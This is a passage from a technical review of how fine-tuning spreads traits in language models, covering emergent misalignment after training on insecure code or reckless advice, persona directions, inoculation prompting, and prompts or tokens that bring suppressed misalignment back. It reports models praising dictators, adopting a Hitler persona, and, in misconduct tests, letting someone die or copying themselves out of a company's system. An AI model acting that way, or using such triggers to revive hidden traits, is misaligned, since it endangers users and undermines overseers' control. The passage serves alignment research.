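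Testing that would require versions of the same answer that differ only in the reason. For the landlord record, each version could advise the tenant to check the notice and then continue with one of these sentences (constructed, with 14 words each):

| Version | Next sentence |
|---|---|
| No reason | Do this today, before you pack anything or start to look at other places. |
| Practical reason | Many tenancies require longer notice than that, so you may not need to move. |
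| Reason about the person | You shouldn't have to uproot your life over a notice that may be invalid. |

One model should write all three versions, and the developer should train several copies on each. The judge should then score what the copies do on other subjects, such as whether they notice the most urgent problem or correct a serious mistake, and should ignore expressions of concern. If the practical reason spread the behaviour as well as the personal one, explaining advice would be enough, and the principle behind the explanation would matter less.

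## Leakage into unrelated tasks

The same generalisation that spreads a caring manner from housing to bereavement can also change the model's behaviour on tasks the developer wanted to leave alone. The caring model might offer condolences in a reply about Python, agree to draft a phishing email it used to refuse, or become worse at programming. A judge that scores caring would detect only the condolences, so each change needs its own test.

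### The trained behaviour in the wrong place

Some of the clearest cases of leakage come from training on very short answers. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained Qwen3 models to classify conversations. Each example contained a conversation and a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it concerned a cyber attack, and the loss covered only the one-token answer.

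A model trained on the cyber question began to flag conversations about chemical harm and misinformation, even though the question was still only about cyber attacks. Martin and Roger call this overflow. To test for sticking, they kept the same kind of conversation but asked whether the user was French instead. The original model answered this correctly, but the trained model kept answering yes for harmful conversations.

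Every training example asked the same question, so a model could fit the data equally well whether or not it used the question. This lack of constraint helped on another task. When the researchers asked the cyber-trained model whether an AI agent had done anything dangerous, it improved 75% as much as it would have with direct training on that task. Sticking didn't occur there, presumably because the agents' transcripts looked very different from the cyber conversations. Later training on ordinary instructions largely removed both overflow and sticking, and only slightly reduced accuracy on the cyber task.

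A bank of written answers gives the model more to learn from than a single token does, but it can have the same flaw. If every housing question in the bank asks for advice, the data fits both "be caring when someone needs advice" and "be caring when the text mentions a landlord". A good test for this kind of leakage would therefore keep a trained subject and change the task, for example by asking the model to translate a landlord's letter into French. De la Fuente and Conmy checked their animal-welfare model with coding and science prompts, which were far from its training subjects, so they could have missed such leakage.

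### Emergent misalignment

A change in an untrained trait is harder to anticipate because the training answers may contain no example of it. The main case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code.

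The frequency depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate was 20% on eight questions chosen because they showed interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained a control on the same flawed code, but with requests that said it was for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Unlike an opposite field, which changes the answers, this control changes only the questions. The result suggests that training on flawed code causes broad misalignment mainly when supplying the code implies bad intent.

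Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5 14B and got much less clear results. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. A more sensitive measure showed a small effect of intent. For 69% of groups of test questions, the first training step on insecure code pushed the model further towards misaligned answers than the first step on educational code. The difference was only about 7% of the push the two versions shared, and a step on harmless chat data pushed harder than either. The educational control therefore can't be relied on to behave the same way in every model.

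Turner and colleagues later built training sets that pair ordinary questions about medicine, personal finance and extreme sports with harmful answers. In one medical example, a user asks whether a new exercise routine and dietary supplements will affect their eligibility to donate blood. The target answer sounds like normal advice, but it falsely says that both disqualify them immediately and that they should stop both for at least six months. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that earlier work found these datasets more effective than insecure code and found that models trained on them gave more coherent answers.

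Answers written by people can have the same effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports training one model on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site, and another on the most downvoted. Both models became more broadly misaligned, especially the one trained on downvoted answers. Training on the better answers from natural pairs is therefore not always harmless, although the aligned-answer controls of Domingues and colleagues showed almost no average shift.

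### How often it occurs

Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, and repeated this with a second random seed for all but one of the open models. The trained models then completed 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and power, and a Claude model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. One prompt began with someone betraying the speaker's trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, but about threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

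They counted a model as emergently misaligned if its average score was significantly lower after insecure code than after secure code. Subtracting the secure-code result matters, because secure code also lowered alignment in some models. Five open models showed the effect in at least one run:

| Model | Difference in run 1 | Difference in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671B | 3.06 | 4.42 |
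| Qwen3, 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, 671B | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3 Base, 30B | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only the first two showed it in both runs, which gives the study's headline figure of 2 out of 12. That count is sensitive to the p-value threshold of 0.05. Llama's first run was just above it, at 0.051. The difference in DeepSeek Base's first run was larger than either of Qwen3 235B's but too uncertain to count.

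Other experiments have found broad misalignment in much smaller models. Li and colleagues trained four models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code and gave them ordinary user prompts. The answers averaged 27.7 out of 100 for harmfulness, compared with 49.9 when a system prompt told the original models to be evil. The 27.7 isn't adjusted for the effect of training on secure code, so part of it may come from fine-tuning in general.

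Differences between the training datasets explain much of the disagreement. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the code with reckless medical advice, all 12 open models became significantly more misaligned. They also cite an earlier result for Qwen3 32B, which gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code but gave them about 42% of the time after training on medical data. Some of the medical effect is closer to transfer than to leakage, because the sentence test includes a category on human safety. But overlap can't explain the whole effect, since Domingues and colleagues excluded overlapping questions and still found a substantial average shift.

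The measured rate also depends on the test and the cut-off. Even for GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein got a rate of 7.5% on the eight original questions, compared with the original 20%. Those questions can also miss milder changes, such as the increase in discrimination that Domingues and colleagues found.

Training length is another difference. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the training data fell, so a model that has barely learned its dataset may look resistant. Schreiber and Goldstein trained every model for one pass through the data, about 40 steps, and longer training might have affected more of the smaller models. On the evidence so far, their low count of affected models applies to short training runs on insecure code, and insecure code produces misalignment far less reliably than bad advice does.

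Larger models may be more susceptible. The correlation between size and the insecure-code effect was 0.67 across 13 models, and 0.90 for medical advice. However, the code result depends on a handful of models above 200 billion parameters, which may differ from the smaller ones in ways other than size.

### Stopping before it appears

Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model every few steps during training and tested these checkpoints for both insecure code and broad misalignment. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model had acquired 93% of its eventual tendency to write insecure code by step 8 of 40, while its alignment score was still close to that of the secure-code control. Misalignment increased sharply after that.

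In the seven runs that ended in emergent misalignment, models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint that did not differ significantly from the control. The figure was at least 90% in five of the seven. Misalignment therefore appeared after most of the learning, but this could still be early in the run, since that last checkpoint fell between steps 8 and 36.

The method probably makes early stopping look somewhat better than it is. A non-significant difference may still be real, particularly with only 720 completions per model. The researchers also searched backwards from the end of training and accepted the first checkpoint that passed, and with several checkpoints to choose from, one could pass by chance. A developer would need to choose the stopping point with one set of questions and confirm it with another.

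For medical advice, early stopping mostly failed. On average, misalignment appeared when the training loss had made only 39% of its eventual improvement, and no model reached 90% before becoming misaligned. This makes sense if the unwanted behaviour is close to the trained one, since it is hard to teach a model to endanger patients and stop before it learns to disregard people's safety.

Other side effects also appear at different times. Training on insecure code made models less truthful in 13 runs and broadly misaligned in seven, with five of the 15 affected runs showing both. Early stopping preserved truthfulness in 11 of the 13. In the other two, truthfulness fell when the model had learned almost none of the coding behaviour, so no useful checkpoint kept its truthfulness. A developer who monitors only broad misalignment could therefore stop too late to keep the model truthful.

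A checkpoint that looks safe may also behave badly under a different system prompt. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek model gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for its secure-code control and 74% for the fully trained model. Under hostile prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3 235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 21% to 27% for its control and just over 50% for the fully trained model. Stopping early seems to have prevented most of the change in DeepSeek, but in Qwen it may have left a change that ordinary prompts didn't reveal.

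OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide access to these checkpoints, so for GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of the task performance, and its alignment gap from the control fell from 2.38 points to 0.56.

### A persona already in the model

Training on bad medical advice can change a model's answers about power or violence. One proposed explanation is that the training answers provide evidence about the kind of speaker who would write them. On this account, the model already has representations of reckless and malicious speakers from pretraining, and fine-tuning makes them more active on every subject. In the two-term example, this persona would be the general tendency g.

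Nadaf looked for such a structure in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Only the description changed, so any difference in the answers' activations came from it. For each of four domains, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference in the 5,120-dimensional activation space.

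The persona directions from different domains had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 would mean that they spanned the same space and random directions would give 0.0008. Such overlap isn't unique to the persona, since directions for formal and casual style overlapped even more, at 0.80. But about 82% of the shared persona structure lay outside the shared style structure.

To test whether this structure matters, Nadaf subtracted the part of the activations that lay along the persona directions, at each chosen layer, throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The rate of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

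The opposite experiment added the persona directions to the original model, which had received no bad advice. Misaligned answers became more common as the addition grew stronger, rising from zero to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. Adding a random vector of the same size had no such effect.

The removal experiment has a serious weakness. The model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour, with its score for following the bad-advice training falling from 0.902 to zero, so it had nothing harmful to generalise. The persona may carry the behaviour from one subject to another, or those directions may be necessary for giving reckless advice at all. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

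The addition experiment shows that the directions are enough to cause broad misalignment, which isn't very surprising because they came from prompts describing a dangerously reckless speaker. Removing them from a model that had already learned the bad advice eliminated only 36% of its misalignment, so either the rest has other causes or removal is less effective after training. Preventing the weights from changing along these directions made essentially no difference to the misalignment rate, which was 26.6% with the restriction and 26.7% without it.

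Li and colleagues dispute that misalignment has a common direction. They fine-tuned models on different datasets and extracted a misalignment direction from each model's activations. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 in the Olmo model (1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated). The similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the medical model lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

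The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Nadaf also found that models fine-tuned on the medical, financial and sports advice datasets changed in similar directions, but those datasets all have the same format. A common persona could therefore explain much of the spread from bad advice without explaining the effects of training on insecure code.

### Similarity to the training questions

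A different explanation is that the model represents some test questions in much the same way as its training questions, so changing its answers to the training questions should also change its answers to those test questions. This fits the role of K in the earlier formula for learning.

Li and colleagues averaged the original model's activations for the training prompts. They then measured how far each of 822 user prompts lay from that average, using one minus the cosine similarity as the distance. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the average usually received more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of models and datasets, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

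This is useful because the distances are available before any training. But the correlation overstates how well they predict the answer to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Zhang and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning to make predictions for individual questions, and these predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in later alignment scores.

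Open-endedness could also produce part of the relationship. More open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the advice datasets, and they also leave more room for a harmful answer. Li and colleagues found no such pattern for insecure code, so open-endedness can't explain the results for that dataset.

They also changed the format of the training data while trying to keep its meaning. For instance, the blood donation question became a request to complete a program that decides whether someone is eligible. Across the datasets they converted, the code version produced about half as much misalignment as the advice version. This supports the similarity explanation, because the test questions resemble requests for advice more than unfinished programs. But a false statement inside a function may imply less about the speaker than bad advice given directly to a patient, which would fit the persona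 explanation too.

Similarity does not explain the effects of small changes in wording. Adding a few random tokens to a question sometimes changed the harmfulness of the answer considerably, but distance had almost no correlation with these changes. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to the fine-tuned model's harmfulness scores correlated better, at 0.53 to 0.75. That direction is less useful for planning, because a developer has to train and test the harmful model before calculating it.

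The researchers see their results as evidence against a general evil persona. When they told the original models to be evil, or showed them eight evil answers, harmfulness had no consistent relationship with distance from the training data. This shows that fine-tuning differs from an explicit instruction, but it doesn't rule out a persona that becomes active mainly on prompts like the ones it was learned on. Distance helps to predict where behaviour will change, but it doesn't explain why bad medical advice should lead to violence or a desire for power, and not just more bad advice.

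### Whether the broad solution is easier to learn

Soligo and colleagues argue that training reaches a broadly misaligned solution more easily than one confined to the training subject, and that the broad solution is more stable. The two-term example shows how this could happen. Most of the change there went into a general feature that counted double.

Zhang and colleagues tried different learning-rate schedules to look for narrower solutions. Some schedules reduced the rate gradually, and others repeatedly raised and lowered it, which might move the weights from one solution to another. They trained Qwen2.5 32B on risky financial advice and searched for a run that had learned the data at least as well as another run while remaining clearly better aligned. They found none, and apparent advantages shrank as they added test questions.

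This supports the argument only weakly, because the schedules changed the path training took but did nothing to favour a narrow solution. The runs may all have reached similar solutions.

Narrower solutions seem to exist. The early DeepSeek checkpoint wrote insecure code without detectable broad misalignment, and Mukherjee and colleagues reduced the spread of unsafe advice by training only the top layers. Zhang and colleagues may not have found a narrower solution because they used financial advice, which probably resembles medical advice, for which early stopping also failed. The most plausible version of the claim is that ordinary training tends towards the broad solution when the training data are close to general questions about harm.

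### Lost capability

Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable without making it harmful, and the size of the loss depends heavily on which model wrote the training answers. The animal-welfare models lost less accuracy on the GPQA science test after training on their own rewrites than on those of GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. De la Fuente and Conmy found that rewrites by a larger Qwen model, from the same family as the trained models, did about as little damage as self-written ones and less than Claude Sonnet 5's. The writer's strength therefore didn't explain the damage.

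The loss was easy to miss on other tests. There was no clear difference in MMLU scores between models trained on their own rewrites and models trained on GPT-4.1's, though both lost some accuracy on mathematics. Warmth training likewise left most models' MMLU scores intact but increased their factual errors. A multiple-choice test with one-letter answers is a poor measure of how well a model can reason at length.

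De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3 32B on Claude-written answers meant to reduce self-interested misbehaviour. In one run, the share of GPQA questions it gave a usable final answer to fell from about 98% to 71%, and allowing longer responses wouldn't have helped. Overall accuracy in that run was 50.5%, so the trained model was right on roughly 71% of the questions it answered, about the same as the original model. But the questions it failed to finish were harder than average, and the original model scored higher on the questions the trained model did finish. Training had therefore made the model less accurate as well as less likely to finish its answers.

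Other researchers had already seen such losses after training on harmless chat. They trained Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on another model's answers to everyday requests, and performance on difficult mathematics often fell sharply. They tested four explanations:

| Possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model imitates a less capable writer | Answers from stronger Claude and GPT models also lowered Qwen's scores |
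| Very improbable answers disrupt the weights | Improbability was only weakly related to the loss, and lists of numbers did less damage despite being less probable |
| Training acts like random noise in the weights | When the training data used two labels in the system prompt, the loss appeared under one label and not the other |
| The model adopts a reasoning style it uses badly | A little training on its own earlier chat answers usually restored most of its performance |

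The researchers favour the last explanation, and the quick recovery is good evidence that the model still has most of its ability. Training a model on its own answers in a pirate's voice also barely harmed its mathematics. An unusual tone therefore seems fairly safe if the model keeps its own way of working through problems, which is encouraging for anyone who wants caring answers.

The role of improbability is less settled than the table suggests. De la Fuente and Conmy compared four writers and found that the damage increased as the writers' answers became less probable to the model being trained. With only four writers, it is hard to separate improbability from other differences between them, such as reasoning style.

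Training on the model's own answers has a cost, because it usually teaches the trait less strongly. In the Qwen3 32B experiments, the target behaviour was a low rate of misconduct in scenarios where the model could let someone die or copy itself out of a company's system:

| Training answers | GPQA accuracy | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | about 70% | about 40–46% |
| Written by Claude | 48% | about 2–3% |
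| Written by Qwen3 32B itself | 61% | 12% |

This trade-off may arise because a model's own answers are already fairly probable, so training on them changes both its behaviour and its abilities less. If that is the whole explanation, training longer on those answers would strengthen the trait but also reduce capability, and their advantage would shrink. Comparing models with equally strong traits would show how much of the advantage remains.

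## Limiting the spread

Most answers in a caring bank might share a fault, such as agreeing with users when they are wrong. Rewriting every answer would fix this directly but may cost too much, and deleting the faulty records would also remove most of the caring examples. Training only the later layers, stopping early and removing a persona direction each limited unwanted spread in some experiments, though removing the persona direction also removed the trained behaviour. The remedies below keep the answers and either change their prompts or add ordinary examples.

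### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that explicitly asks for the unwanted trait. In the caring bank, every record might get the system prompt "You agree with whatever the user believes." The developer fine-tunes on the unchanged answers, then removes the instruction after training. The developer hopes the model will learn to be caring in general but to agree with mistakes only when told to.

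Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether a training prompt can separate two traits that always occur together in the training data. They rewrote the answers to short mathematics problems in Spanish, all in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits, which carried over to general chat requests. When the same answers were paired with the training prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered chat requests in English but still often in capitals. With "You always capitalize your responses", it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The separation wasn't perfect, because the Spanish instruction also weakened the capitals in GPT-4.1, though not in Qwen2.5 7B.

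A developer can also add the instruction to only some records. When half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, adding the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French.

The method also works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets, including insecure code, and broad misalignment fell sharply in each case. The models still wrote insecure code without the prompt. Anthropic published a parallel study of the same technique, in which the training prompts asked for code that cheats on its tests.

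### Why it might work

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. In the two-term example, the gradient on each term was 1 minus the target answer's probability, or 0.8 at a probability of 0.20. If an instruction to agree with mistaken users raises the probability of agreeing from 0.20 to 0.95 before training begins, the gradient falls to 0.05, and one step strengthens the general tendency to agree by a sixteenth as much.

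Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The inoculation prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. A similar prompt about Alice, a character who speaks in capitals, had a weaker effect.

If the explanation is right, the instruction has to produce the trait before training starts, but it often doesn't. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful advice frequently failed to elicit it, possibly because the untrained model refused. A prompt telling the model to play a wicked adviser worked better. A developer can check whether an instruction works by sampling a few dozen answers before training.

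The instruction also shouldn't elicit everything in the training answers, because then the model learns nothing from them, not even the part the developer wanted.

Another drawback is that the developer has to know what is wrong with the data. Mallen, who worked on the Anthropic study, reports that supervised fine-tuning needed quite specific instructions for the best results. The general prompt about malice worked on three datasets, so specific instructions are not always necessary. But Tan and colleagues also found that changing a single word of the prompt could noticeably change its effect.

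### A trait tied to the training prompt

The main objection is that the trait may not have weakened. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that a model can tie whatever it learns to any constant feature of its training prompts, which they call conditionalisation. Suppose every example of bad medical advice follows the sentence "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." The model may learn to give bad advice mainly after that sentence. A test without it would then show an improvement, even though the sentence has nothing to do with medicine.

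The researchers tested whether models tie trained traits to the training prompt, using seven setups from the two original studies. In one setup, the training answers were in French and playful, and the researchers wanted to keep only the French. Irrelevant sentences in the training prompts partly or fully suppressed some of the traits. A fixed inoculation prompt suppressed both the French and the playfulness, as expected if the model had tied both to the prompt.

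They then replaced the fixed prompt with thousands of rewordings, so the model had no exact wording to rely on. Most of the French came back and the playfulness increased only slightly, but this was one of the better results. In most setups the unwanted trait came back too, and on insecure code the rewordings eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment.

The results were not uniform. Irrelevant sentences made Spanish and capitals spread *more* to chat requests. Each condition had only one training run. Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalisation explains part of inoculation's effect, but they can't say how much.

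Their results suggest some controls for anyone testing the method:

- Train a model with an irrelevant prompt in place of the inoculation prompt. Any improvement in this model comes from the change of prompt, not from what the prompt asks for.
- Train another with many rewordings of the inoculation prompt, and check which traits come back.
- Test every model with and without its training prompt, and measure the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one.
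- Include a baseline with the same ordinary prompt in training and testing. Even switching from one neutral prompt to another between the two reduced emergent misalignment.

Tan and colleagues' experiments give some evidence that a fixed prompt alone is not enough to reduce emergent misalignment. One effective prompt described a model whose code often has subtle errors. A placebo with almost the same wording, which mentioned only that users often ask for code, did not reduce emergent misalignment. Riché and Warncke themselves think that inoculation acts mainly on the unwanted trait when it works well, so the disagreement is mostly about how often it works well.

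### Prompts that bring the trait back

Even after genuine inoculation, a model can still show the trait when asked to, and sometimes without being asked. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt about a malicious assistant. The model then gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original GPT-4.1 and a model trained on secure code did not.

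Another experiment used data that gives a model a persona based on Hitler. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in the training format. Most models trained with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so without it, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the prompt was present. The rate was also substantial under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied greatly between training runs. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording brought the persona back.

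The same study revisits the educational control, in which the requests explain that the insecure code is for a course. GPT-4.1 trained on that data looked aligned on ordinary questions, but when the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class, it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o did so 0.3% of the time.

Training GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately false trivia answers, instead of another model's, reduced misaligned answers under the exact training prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. Prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt no longer had any effect. The benefit did not appear in Qwen3 32B.

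*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought a suppressed behaviour back more strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one it was in during training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than shared words or meaning did, so wording alone doesn't show which prompts are risky. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in two sizes of Qwen2.5.

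### Adding clean examples

One weakness of inoculating every record is that the model never sees an example of good behaviour under an ordinary prompt. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, added such examples. In six setups, they wrote two answers to each request: a clean one with only the wanted trait and a mixed one with both the wanted and unwanted traits. They kept 5% of the clean answers, repeated these to fill a quarter of the training run, and paired them with varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait. The remaining examples were mixed answers with the inoculation prompt.

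On average, this method reduced leakage and preserved more of the wanted trait than inoculating everything. Repeating the clean examples only partly explains this, because the same repetition under the inoculation prompt helped less. The method also gave higher average scores on mathematics and general knowledge than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data (5% clean answers and 95% mixed ones).

Answers trained under ordinary prompts need to be clean, because mixed answers there raised leakage substantially. Clean answers under the inoculation prompt did little harm, so a developer who is unsure about a record should inoculate it.

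Training only on a full set of clean answers still gave lower average leakage. A developer whose bank already has a good answer to every question should use those answers, and keep inoculation for data that is too expensive to repair.

### Inoculating with an invented word

A user can type an English inoculation prompt, or something close to it, and recover the trait. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replaced the English with a new token that users cannot type. They first taught a model what the token means, using about a thousand requests, each with one answer that had the unwanted trait and one that didn't. This is the format of a paired bank, with both fields used. The model learned to answer questions such as whether a given answer contains the new word, and training changed only the numbers representing that word.

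Africa and Holmes then fine-tuned the model on faulty examples with the word as the entire system prompt, and on clean examples with ordinary prompts. They deleted the word before release.

They measured leakage by scoring answers under prompts that didn't request the unwanted trait, ranging from no prompt to an unrelated persona. They also typed in the English instruction and close variants of it, then counted misaligned answers. The table averages the results for dangerous sports and financial advice over three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters.

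| Label on the faulty examples | Leakage (0–1) | Misaligned answers when someone types the English instruction |
|---|---|---|
| English instruction | 0.126 | 17.9% |
| New token without a taught meaning | 0.152 | 2.0% |
| New token with a taught meaning | 0.129 | 1.8% |

The invented word did not reduce leakage compared with the English instruction, but it made the trait much harder for users to bring back. This required teaching the word a meaning. The untaught token began as a copy of the word "thing", and on two of the models, typing "thing" restored the trait almost completely. With the taught word, none of 21 kinds of typed prompt made sports or financial advice noticeably more dangerous than the original model's.

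The trait remains in the model and returns when the word is put back in the prompt. An automated search using the model's weights found other prompts that restored much of the trait in Gemma and part of it in OLMo, but not in Qwen. An earlier version of the idea was easier to undo. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a model trained with a special quarantine token became more misaligned when a prompt merely mentioned "quarantine mode".

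Inoculation with the invented word failed on sycophancy, which matters for a caring bank. Qwen endorsed users' wrong answers 29.8% of the time with no inoculation, 27.4% with the invented word, and 17.7% with an English instruction and clean examples. The invented word also failed on harassment, and OLMo lost part of the wanted trait. An alternative called GRAFT directs the changes from faulty examples into separate weights, then deletes those weights. GRAFT usually leaked less, but on sports advice in Gemma it preserved the wanted trait in only 13% of answers, compared with 89% for the invented word.

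### Mixing in the model's own answers

Inoculation does not address the loss of ability that comes from training on another model's writing. De la Fuente and Conmy tested replay as a remedy for that loss. They returned to Qwen3 32B and the 9,963 Claude-written answers meant to reduce self-interested misconduct, and added 2,956 answers that Qwen had written to everyday requests. Qwen's answers made up about 23% of the mixture.

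| Training data | GPQA accuracy | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | about 70% | about 40–46% |
| Claude-written answers | 48% | about 2–3% |
| The same, with Qwen's answers mixed in from the start | 69% | 4% |
| The same, with Qwen's answers added afterwards | 71% | about 41–47% |

(The last range reflects two different figures that the study gives for one scenario.)

Replay restored almost all of the lost accuracy, but the misconduct rate stayed low only when the Qwen answers were included in training from the start. This is probably because training on the Claude-written answers in a mixed run keeps correcting any drift away from the trained behaviour. In a later run on ordinary answers alone, nothing in the loss preserves that behaviour. The run with added answers didn't start from exactly the same model as the others, so the direction of the difference is more reliable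 than its size.

Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the replay answers. It was 72% with Qwen's answers and 39% with Claude Sonnet's answers to the same everyday requests. Misconduct stayed at about 1% in both cases. This was a single run with one outside model, but it suggests that not all harmless data would restore the ability.

De la Fuente and Conmy also tried omitting from the loss the 5% of tokens that were least probable under the original model. This gave 63% accuracy and 4% misconduct without extra data. Combining it with replay raised misconduct to 14%.

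GPQA tests only one kind of ability, and the model might still reason badly on questions close to the Claude-written ones. Replay may also hide leakage. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat, and the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the misalignment rate was 22% with only 20% insecure code in the data. A developer who uses replay should also test with prompts that resemble the faulty data.

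### What later training erases

If a company teaches a model to be caring and then fine-tunes it on the company's support conversations, the fine-tuning can undo the earlier training even if the conversations aren't cold. De la Fuente and Conmy took two finished versions of Qwen3 32B, released with *Model Spec Midtraining*, and trained both further on Qwen's own answers to everyday requests. GPQA accuracy recovered in both, but misconduct rose back towards its original level.

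The version trained only on answers lost 88% of its improvement in conduct at its worst point. The version first trained on documents about the intended principles lost 39%. If training had lowered misconduct from 40% to 10%, these losses would raise it to about 36% and 22%. Each version had only one run of further training.

Training on documents doesn't always have lasting effects, as Brazilek and Tidmarsh's animal-welfare experiment showed. This may be because their models weren't trained on matching answers afterwards.

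Other comparisons suggest that replay during the original training also helps a behaviour last. Behaviours trained with full fine-tuning and with LoRA lasted about equally long. Continuing to train the same LoRA matrices erased more of the behaviour than merging them into the model and training a new set. Most of these comparisons also rest on single runs.

The loss of a trained behaviour is easy to overlook because scores on ability tests improve as the behaviour disappears. Anyone who relies on a trained behaviour, wanted or not, has to measure it again after every later round of training. This includes researchers who study models deliberately trained to have bad traits, since a trait that fades during an experiment can make a detection method look worse than it is.

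The same erasure can seem to remove an unwanted trait but leave some of it behind. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chat examples. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from standard tests, but 0.41% remained under a coding prompt. A wanted behaviour might likewise survive on prompts similar to its training data. The misconduct tests were very different from the training conversations, so we can't tell from them whether it did.

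### The remedies compared

In the rows on inoculation, "trained behaviour" means the trait the developer wants to keep. A dash marks an effect these experiments did not measure.

| Remedy | Trained behaviour | Transfer | Leakage | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed inoculation prompt | Often weaker | Sometimes weaker | Lower on ordinary prompts, but similar prompts can restore it | Little change in following instructions |
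| Inoculation with clean examples | Better preserved | – | Lower than with a fixed prompt | Slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning |
| Inoculation with an invented word | Preserved in two of three models | – | Similar to an English prompt with clean examples, but harder to trigger | – |
| On-model replay from the start | – | Preserved in misconduct tests | May remain behind cues from the faulty data | Almost fully restored |
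| Ordinary training afterwards | – | Mostly erased in misconduct tests | Much lower, with traces left | Restored |
| Training only later layers | Equal by design of the comparison | Lower for unsafe advice, unchanged for sycophancy | – | – |
| Early stopping | Mostly preserved for insecure code | – | Avoided for insecure code, mostly not for medical advice | Truthfulness usually preserved |
| Removing a persona direction during training | Lost | – | Eliminated | – |
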